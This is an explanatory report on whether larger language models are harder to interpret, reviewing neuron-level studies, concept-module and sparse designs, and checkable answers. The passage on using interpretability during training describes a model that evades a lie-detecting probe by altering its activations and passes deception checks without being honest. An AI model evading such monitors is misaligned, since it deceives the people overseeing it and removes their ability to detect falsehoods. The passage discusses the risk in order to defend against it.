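In both examples people can check the results, the astronomers by looking at the sky and the writer by reading her own document. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together has no such check, and a mistake could harm her. Sarkar's conclusion therefore holds only for some uses of a model. He expects larger models to be more general, so the same model will do both trivial and risky work. The developer of such a model can't justify leaving it unexplained by pointing out that most users only want help with spelling.

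## What do measurements across model sizes show?

To find out whether size makes models harder to explain, researchers must test the same kind of explanation on models of different sizes. The tests of models' own explanations described earlier showed no consistent trend with size. Most of the other evidence is about single neurons. Every network has them, and researchers can compare them without first training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, for each model.

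A model's size could affect both how hard it is to tell what one neuron does and how many neurons someone has to examine to explain an output. A larger model might have clearer neurons and still be harder to explain, because each output depends on far more of them.

### Human judges and vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image-recognition models, none of them generative. The smallest, GoogLeNet, was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. The researchers thought larger models might be easier to interpret, partly because with more units, fewer unrelated concepts would have to share one.

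Each participant saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new pictures and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Someone who works out that the unit responds to wheels, for example, can answer correctly, while someone who guesses would be right about 50% of the time. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each one. They collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people.

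When the example pictures were real photographs, people scored about 80% on every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two newest designs did slightly worse. The models' own accuracy on a standard test varied far more, from about 60% to 85%.

More training data didn't help either. Zimmermann and colleagues compared two designs, each trained once on 1 million pictures and once on 400 million. But the versions with more data also had a different training task, matching pictures to captions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

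The 80% score overstates how clear the units are, because the new pictures were those that activated each unit most and least. With less extreme pictures, people did much worse. The study also covers only a 13-fold range of sizes, and its largest model is tiny by today's standards. The study is evidence that units did not become clearer as vision models grew, but only weak evidence that they became less clear.

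### The case against superposition

Neurons in language models used to look much less readable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet described earlier, researchers had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse-autoencoder features, then use each explanation to predict activations it had not seen. The predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also examined 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents this as the usual finding and gives superposition as a cause.

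Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that view at OpenAI and now works at the startup Goodfire, rejected it in October 2026. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which had a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report by MIT Technology Review.

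Another famous example was a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination.

Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. Other researchers had introduced design improvements to help deep layers learn. With those improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

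Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. On this account, a network with too few neurons uses broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones in the same neuron.

This is hard to reconcile with the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which newer designs were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The two studies covered different parts of the networks, since Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers and Cammarata's most striking result concerns the last one. A good way to resolve the conflict would be to have judges assess Cammarata's networks without knowing which version they are looking at.

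### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most neurons that still seem to do several things to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The first and last seem unrelated, but "diy" connects them.

Under superposition, the same neuron could have combined "diy" with French kings, and many other combinations would have worked about as well, so nobody could learn anything from the one the network made. If Cammarata is right, researchers can learn why a neuron responds to two things by following the links between them.

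A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that can output both has two poles. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

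By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even on its most lenient measure. The two figures are not evidence that models became more interpretable, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90% figure, because it depends on how researchers count the concepts a neuron represents. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, so it seems to represent more concepts if weak activations count. Researchers also have to decide whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages are one concept or two.

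Recursive generalization also makes it easier to treat a neuron that responds to a mixture of concepts as if it had a single meaning. A determined reader can connect almost any two concepts through links as loose as the one from "iy" to "do it yourself". A better test is whether a description of the neuron predicts its behavior on new text.

### Testing the neurons of one language model

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire ran that test the following month on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and a "shared expert" processes every token.

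The first test measured how many neurons matter. On each token, it kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but it is larger than it sounds. By the loss formula given earlier, Chinchilla's loss would have been 2.9% higher if its developers had trained it with only about a sixth of the computation. The formula is only a rough guide to a different model, but the comparison suggests that the weak activations improve the model's predictions.

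Tigges and colleagues next looked at what each neuron does by tracing which earlier parts of the network activate it and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second function related to tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

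AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely mentions the subject a neuron responds to, such as Colorado. A harder test was to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of a passage that activated it strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off, which worsened the predictions of the model containing it, and then put the estimated activations in its place. This recovered 73% of the prediction quality that a replacement could have recovered.

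These results are good evidence that short descriptions capture what many neurons do when strongly active. But the results come from one model, so they cannot show whether neurons get easier or harder to describe as models get larger.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron might respond to unrelated inputs but always have the same effect. When a neuron is active, it multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the numbers that later layers use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens, described earlier, to find out which words these additions make more likely.

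One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, makes the word "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs alone would suggest that the neuron responds to hacking and the Bible. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact.

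A neuron with a clear effect may still explain little about an answer. If a user asks why the model named John as the author of the Gospel, the neuron shows only that the model pushed towards "John", which the user could already see from the answer. The reason lies in whatever activated the neuron, and the two inputs that activated it have only the name in common.

Clear neurons are nonetheless useful to developers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

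### How many neurons a prediction needs

The most direct evidence on size is in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026), which reports tests on 23 open language models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep for each token to stop the loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper.

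In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number needed still rose:

36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the other three families of dense models (those without separate experts). The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, adjusts for the families' different size ranges.

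| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise for each doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

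In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. But the rate varied a lot between families, so model size alone does not determine how many neurons are needed. Granite's smallest model needed 121,000, while OLMo's largest, which has more than three times as many parameters, needed 105,000.

Both sides of the dispute can cite these figures. Someone who thinks networks are clean can point out that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each token. Someone who thinks scaling makes models harder to explain can reply that the work of reading an explanation depends on the number of neurons used, which is still higher in the larger models. If each neuron had a ten-word description, a person reading 350 words a minute would need nearly seven hours to read the descriptions for one token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and 17 eight-hour days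 in the largest.

Cammarata's estimate of how many neurons are readable does not change this. If researchers could not describe 3% of the neurons in the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, about 420 neurons per token would be unexplained in the smallest and about 8,600 in the largest. To leave the same number unexplained in both, the unexplained share would have to be about 20 times smaller in the largest model.

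These counts probably overstate how many neurons are needed to explain one answer. The 286,000 neurons preserve almost everything about the model's prediction, including its spelling, grammar and style. Someone who asks why a chatbot recommended one drug over another only needs the neurons that caused that choice, which may be far fewer. inneratom-ai did not measure how that smaller number changes with model size.

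Limiting the rise in loss to 2.9% for every model may make larger models look better than they are. A large model's loss is already close to that of a perfect predictor, so the same percentage rise undoes more of its training. According to the loss formula, a 2.9% rise gives Chinchilla the loss it would have had with about a sixth of its training computation. For the imaginary model with ten times the parameters and data, the fraction is about a twenty-sixth. If inneratom-ai had allowed each model to lose the same proportion of its training, the larger ones would probably have needed even more neurons.

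### Experts and routers

inneratom-ai also re-examined the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. Their 7.8% covered only the neurons in the experts that the router chose, and they left the shared expert untouched. Including the shared expert raises the share to about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of separately in each layer, makes better use of them, and then 12% is enough.

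A router can also make neurons look clearer than they are. If it sends an expert only words about food, every neuron in that expert will seem to respond only to food. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent clarity. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

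inneratom-ai counted neurons without asking what each one does, so the study does not test Cammarata's 90% figure. The researchers say they will do that next.

### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Several researchers objected to Cammarata's essay soon after it appeared. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression, because people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

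Potts made his comment before the Goodfire paper came out. The paper's tests address part of it by showing that, at least for one model, the descriptions predict activations on new text and so are more than hunches.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A researcher could label most of a model's neurons without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

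Hilton's organisation has a demanding test for understanding a network, which is to learn more about its outputs from its workings than by running it on random inputs. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one prompt in ten million. A tester who tries a million random prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but someone who understood the mechanism might still be able to estimate the risk. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), which Hilton co-wrote, reports progress towards this goal on networks with random parameters and on trained networks with two layers, which are far simpler than any chatbot.

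Nanda's reaction fits the approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where his team judges methods by whether they help with specific problems. By that standard, readable neurons are a modest advance, since Shone and Dunlap found that trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Goodfire researchers Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's behaviour small groups of neurons can explain. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that work together on many prompts. To count as an explanation, a group had to pass two main tests: removing it had to change the model's prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction mostly intact.

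One group of six neurons makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model gave "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top prediction was "crucial". Of the 86,016 neurons in the layers involved, these six and four others were enough to preserve most predictions. Those four rank among the most important neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect because the other five compensated.

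The method found thousands of such groups, for tasks including addition, closing brackets and copying a name from earlier in the text. But they explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on only 10.3% of new prompts. Groups that worked across at least twelve layers did so on 3.3%.

The method may have missed small groups of neurons for some of the remaining prompts, and others may depend on too many neurons for any small group to explain. Either way, these figures are a better guide than the 90% to how often someone could explain an answer with a few neurons. The explanation would often be about grammar or formatting, but a user is more likely to want to know why the model gave a particular piece of advice.

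*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the difficulty of interpreting a model depends on the prompts researchers use. This matters because researchers want to understand models largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary web pages may be harder to describe on the strange prompts that cause such behaviour. testingthewaters also expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to work on companies' private models, but notes that nobody outside those companies can check.

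### More data at the same size

People who warn about scaling usually mean both larger models and more data. No published study has measured how more data affects the neurons of a leading generative model when its size stays the same. The comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues comes closest, but it used small vision models and changed the training task along with the data. The study by inneratom-ai compares finished models of different sizes, but developers often train larger models on more text, so differences between the models may reflect data as well as size.

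The experiment would also help settle the dispute over superposition. As a model of fixed size learns from more text, it has more concepts to store in the same number of neurons. If superposition is right, its neurons should respond to more unrelated things, whereas if Cammarata is right, they should respond to broader groups of related things, and a person should still be able to find the connection.

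Developers could get some of this evidence without training new models, by using copies of a model saved during training. Each later copy has the same number of neurons but has learned from more text. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and reports that they grow by recursive generalization in every case examined so far. A stricter study would have people or models describe neurons from each copy without knowing which copy they came from, then test how well the descriptions predict activations on new text. A single company could do this with its own best model, although it would need to account for changes in the training procedure between early and late copies.

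## Can a large model be built to be explainable without losing ability?

The methods described so far explain models that developers trained for performance alone. Developers could instead train a model to be easier to explain. The usual worry is that this reduces ability, because a model limited to ways of working that people can follow may not be able to use the ones that predict best. If the loss of ability is small and doesn't grow with model size, scaling and explainability need not conflict.

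### Rudin's case against a trade-off

Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions and denies that they have to be less accurate. One of her examples is a three-rule model that uses age, sex and past offences to predict arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that many models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

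Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data in which each column means something to a person. A language model receives tokens and must learn which combinations of them express sarcasm or describe a drug interaction. An interpretable model that writes as well as a leading chatbot may exist, but her examples don't show that it does or how to find it.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write every parameter of small networks directly, without any training, and told the agents to keep the networks understandable. On 13 tasks with known procedures, such as multiplication and sorting, the best agent's networks answered every test question correctly. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters. A fresh copy of the agent could rebuild a working network for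 each task from a description of at most 200 words.

Ordinary language was much harder. The best network for judging whether a sentence was positive or negative used 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that counted positive words as negative after a negation. The networks did worse at recognising paraphrases than if they had always given the most common answer. Nobody can yet write a fully readable chatbot this way, so other researchers have tried to make part of a larger, trained model readable.

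### Building an answer from concepts

The largest such attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, describes how it works. Just before the model scores possible next tokens, a "concept module" divides its internal state into parts:

1. The ordinary layers turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, the internal state.
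2. A small network estimates how strongly each of 33,732 named concepts is present, from 0 to 1. Each concept has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each list by the concept's strength and adds up the results.
3. A second small network does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model finds for itself during training.
4. The module subtracts both sums from the internal state. Whatever is left over is the residual.
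5. The model adds the three parts together and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The last calculation only multiplies and adds, so each part's share of a token's score is exact:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Suppose someone asks a model whether she can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and the model is about to write the word "bleeding". The numbers in this example are invented.

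| Source of the score for "bleeding" | Points |
|---|---|
| Named concept "anticoagulant drugs" | 3.6 |
| Named concept "safety warnings" | 1.4 |
| Unnamed concepts | 2.0 |
| Residual | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 |

Because the three parts always add up to the original state, the module doesn't remove any information the model could use. Training encourages the model to use concepts by rewarding it for detecting the named ones correctly. It also optimizes the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss without duplicating them, and randomly drops part of the residual so that the model can't depend on it.

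To train the named concepts, Guide Labs used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merge them into the 33,732 concepts and label the training text a passage at a time. In a check of 100 concepts, people saw only the words most typical of each. They recognised a concept in 55% of cases and found the list incoherent in 17%.

### Four measures of interpretability

Guide Labs trained small autoregressive models, which write one token at a time as most chatbots do, and small diffusion models, which start with a block of blanks and fill them in. It trained both kinds with and without the concept module. In both kinds of concept model, four measures improved as compute increased:

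- Concept loss, which is lower when the model detects the right named concepts in new text.
- Independence loss, which is lower when named and unnamed concepts carry less of the same information.
- Concept contribution, the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual.
- Concept alignment, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well the words a concept promotes fit its name.

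The first two improved mainly with the number of parameters, and alignment improved mainly with the amount of training data. The researchers then used the small diffusion models to predict the results for Steerling, once from its total compute and once from its size and data separately.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
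| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Steerling's independence loss was better than the prediction from compute, which is the comparison the paper highlights. But it was far worse than the prediction from size and data, which had fitted the small models better.

The improvement may also have levelled off well before Steerling's size. In a preliminary test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an alignment of about 3.7 with less than a hundredth of Steerling's compute. During Steerling's own pretraining, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell to 3.73, while the independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes the rise in independence loss to training settings that changed during the run. This means the run isn't a clean test of more data at a fixed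 size, but it shows that more data doesn't guarantee clearer concepts.

The smallest model had an internal state of only 320 numbers in which to represent the same 33,732 named concepts as the larger models, so some of the improvement with size probably comes from having more room to represent them. Because the set of concepts was fixed, the study shows that larger models handle those concepts better, but not that the concepts account for everything else a larger model learns.

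Concept contribution is the easiest measure to misread because it includes unnamed concepts, which make up three quarters of the total. In the example above, concepts supply 7 of the 8 points, or 87.5%. The figure would be the same if named concepts supplied 1 of those 7 points and unnamed concepts the other 6, but the user would then learn very little.

### Does the cost grow with compute?

Guide Labs reports that the concept module causes a "small, fixed" offset in scaling rather than a growing penalty. The offset is between exponents, though, and not between losses. For each kind of model, the researchers fitted a simple power law to the best loss at each level of compute:

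loss = a × C^(−α)

C is the compute used in training, a is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls. A fixed difference in α has a larger effect with every increase in compute. If concepts instead raised the loss by a fixed percentage, the penalty would be the same for a model of any size.

Even a tiny reduction in α matters more as compute grows. If concepts reduced α by 0.001, a million-fold increase in compute would add about 1.4% to the concept model's loss relative to an ordinary model's (10^(6 × 0.001) ≈ 1.014). With α at 0.05, making up that 1.4% would take roughly a third more compute (1.014^20 ≈ 1.32).

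The measured differences are much larger and favour the concept models. The table also gives the estimated remaining loss, E in the earlier loss formula.

| Kind of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Remaining loss without concepts | Remaining loss with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

There are good reasons not to believe the autoregressive figures, which imply that the concept model's loss would fall by an extra 13% over a million-fold increase in compute. The concept module made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling's. The smallest concept models therefore did unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look faster, as the researchers acknowledge. The same kind of power law predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling, which reached 2.72. A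 formula that allows for a remaining loss came closer, at 2.61. But concepts should not change the remaining loss, which depends only on the text, so the large differences in the table suggest that these estimates are unreliable too.

The range of compute is also narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The largest budget was about 17 times the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times for concept models. Steerling extends the range much further, but Guide Labs did not train an ordinary version of it for comparison. The study therefore found no sign that concept models fall further behind ordinary ones as compute increases, but it could not have detected a small effect. The uncertainty in each exponent is ±0.002 to ±0.004, which is larger than the 0.001 in the example.

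### What Steerling can do

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025. Guide Labs points out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap was wider after the models were trained to follow instructions, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on six tests and five of the other models averaging 45.4%.

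These gaps don't show how much ability the concepts take away, because Steerling also had less training on mathematics and code, and a poor choice of settings damaged its general knowledge during pretraining. An experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model gives better evidence. The researchers removed the residual, so that every prediction had to come from concepts. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from about 36% to 31%, and the loss was clearly higher throughout training. Within this design, making every prediction fully explainable reduces performance, which is why Guide Labs kept the residual.

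The module also lets developers strengthen or suppress a concept directly. In a test with 72 concepts, this made the chosen topic appear more strongly than prompting for it did, but the text was worse. The final base model got a combined score of 1.15 out of 2 with this method, while an earlier version got 1.16 with prompting alone.

### What a named concept can hide

A concept's name may describe only part of the information the concept contains. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also contains information about gender. An employer who asks why a chatbot chose Anna might see a high score for "professional experience". If that concept also responded to women's names, the explanation would mislead the employer even though the arithmetic was exact.

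This problem, called leakage, can arise because training rewards better predictions, and hidden information in a concept may improve them. To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels at least half the time during pretraining. It phased out the labels in the next stage because users' questions come without them. None of the four measures directly tests for leakage.

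The module also explains only the last step. The layers before it determine how strongly each concept is present, and they are no easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model. The patient would learn that "anticoagulant drugs" led the model to write "bleeding", but not why the model classed the combination as dangerous. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

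### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the steps themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code. After each update, they set most parameters to zero, keeping only the largest values in each table of parameters. In the sparsest models, about 1 parameter in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

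The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark.

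Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of a language model have passed a test as strict as predicting a failure that researchers had not yet seen.

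In these experiments, enlarging a model while keeping the same number of non-zero parameters made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. A researcher also needed about a day to understand one circuit, even though the team had picked circuits that looked simple.

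Gao and colleagues consider these models extremely inefficient and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They have also tried training a sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between the two. This could avoid replacing the ordinary model, but the results are preliminary, and users would again depend on how well the sparse model matches the original.

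### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the idea that sparse models are easier to interpret. It found that people can assign individual meanings to many of the nonzero parameters, far more often than in ordinary models.

Other researchers limit how many neurons or features are active at once, without restricting the parameters. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. When a language model used written descriptions of neurons to predict which passages would activate them, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss.

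In one story, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's confidence that a hungry character was looking for something to "eat". Across 15 other examples, the median was 12 neurons. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to match its loss, although most were inactive at any moment.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a larger model in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Before each layer's neurons, the model turns its internal state into a small selection from a huge list of features, and the neurons receive only the information in that selection. The model therefore has to use these features, whereas it may not use the ones a sparse autoencoder finds. In tests, the features matched known concepts at least as well as a sparse autoencoder's did, and they worked better for changing the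 model's behaviour.

The software saves memory by calculating each feature's direction from a formula instead of storing it. Training the model at 1.3 billion parameters still took 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability. Mack and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for models whose parameters are mostly zero.

| Design | Largest model described | What people can read | Extra cost |
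|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module | 8 billion parameters | The last step before each token | Uncertain, no growth found in small models |
| Sparse features | 1.3 billion parameters | What each layer's neurons receive | 8 to 14 times the training compute |
| Sparse parameters | Tens of millions of non-zero parameters | Complete circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the training compute |

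The designs that make more of the calculation readable have reduced ability more and worked only in smaller models. So the trade-off that Rudin denies for tables of data exists for language models built with present methods. The difference between the last two rows suggests that better methods could reduce it.

### Using interpretability during training

A developer could also keep an ordinary design and use interpretability tools to control what the model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares current training to a lottery ticket, because developers only find out afterwards what a model has learned. The company wants to inspect each change to the model before it happens.

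Goodfire gives the example of a model learning from mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. An ordinary update would teach the model both the mathematics and the style. Goodfire uses features from a sparse autoencoder to label what the update would strengthen, so that a developer could accept the mathematics and reject the style. Deleting the part of the update that carries the style fails, because the model learns to represent the style another way. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this, but that so far they shape only relatively simple behaviours.

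One objection to training a model with an interpretability tool is that the model will learn to evade the tool. If developers reward a model when a probe for false statements finds none, the model might keep making them but change its activations so that the probe misses them. Goodfire reports that it avoided this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The method reduced false statements, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy represents as true.

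Another objection is that a tool used in training is no longer an independent test. Amodei wants to use interpretability to check finished models for deception, but a model trained to pass a tool's checks may pass them without being honest. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. That helps only if the two sets miss different things, which is doubtful if both assume that every concept is a direction in the model's activations.

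Steerling has a milder version of this problem, because its training directly rewards low concept loss, low independence loss and a small residual. Good results on those measures show that the training worked as intended, but people would need other tests to check whether the explanations are faithful.

No leading commercial model is publicly known to use any of these designs. Cost is enough to explain why companies don't use sparse parameters, but it is a weaker explanation for the concept module, which Guide Labs estimates would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. Companies may instead want proof that the module does not reduce ability at large scale. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, would provide much better evidence than the small models do. Steerling's pretraining took about three weeks on 320 processors, so a large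 AI company could easily afford the comparison.

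## What can replace an explanation, and where does the law still demand one?

If large models can never be fully explained, people may need other grounds for trusting them. Tan and Liu suggest relying less on understanding a model's mechanism and more on evidence that it behaves reliably, such as extensive testing, measures of its uncertainty and open reporting of its known failures. They think regulators may also have to focus on performance and outcomes. London's argument from medicine supports a similar policy.

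Such evidence can come from checking an answer directly, measuring how often the model is right, or prompting it to rate its confidence and testing whether those ratings match its accuracy.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics has the clearest examples of trust without explanation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions two from this year. One is AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a formalization in the proof language Lean 4 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.

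A Lean proof states a theorem in a formal language and derives it from axioms and earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a model found it by guessing. The reader doesn't have to trust the model, only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to inspect.

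The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A theorem that seems to be about ordinary subtraction may therefore be about something else, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, though this usually takes much less work than reading the proof.

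Most questions have no such checker. Nobody can prove in Lean that two drugs are safe together, because the answer depends on facts about the human body. Sometimes a program can check part of an answer. Suppose a chatbot calculates a dose of 180 mg for a 12 kg child, at 15 mg per kilogram. A calculator can confirm the multiplication, but not that 15 mg per kilogram is the right dose for this medicine or that the child weighs 12 kg.

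### Measuring how often a model is right

When nobody can check an answer directly, researchers can measure how often the model gets similar questions right. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a large test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, and *Science* published the study in October. The system works like a panel of AI doctors who propose and debate diagnoses. It starts without all the facts, so it has to ask questions, order tests and decide when it has enough information to give a diagnosis.

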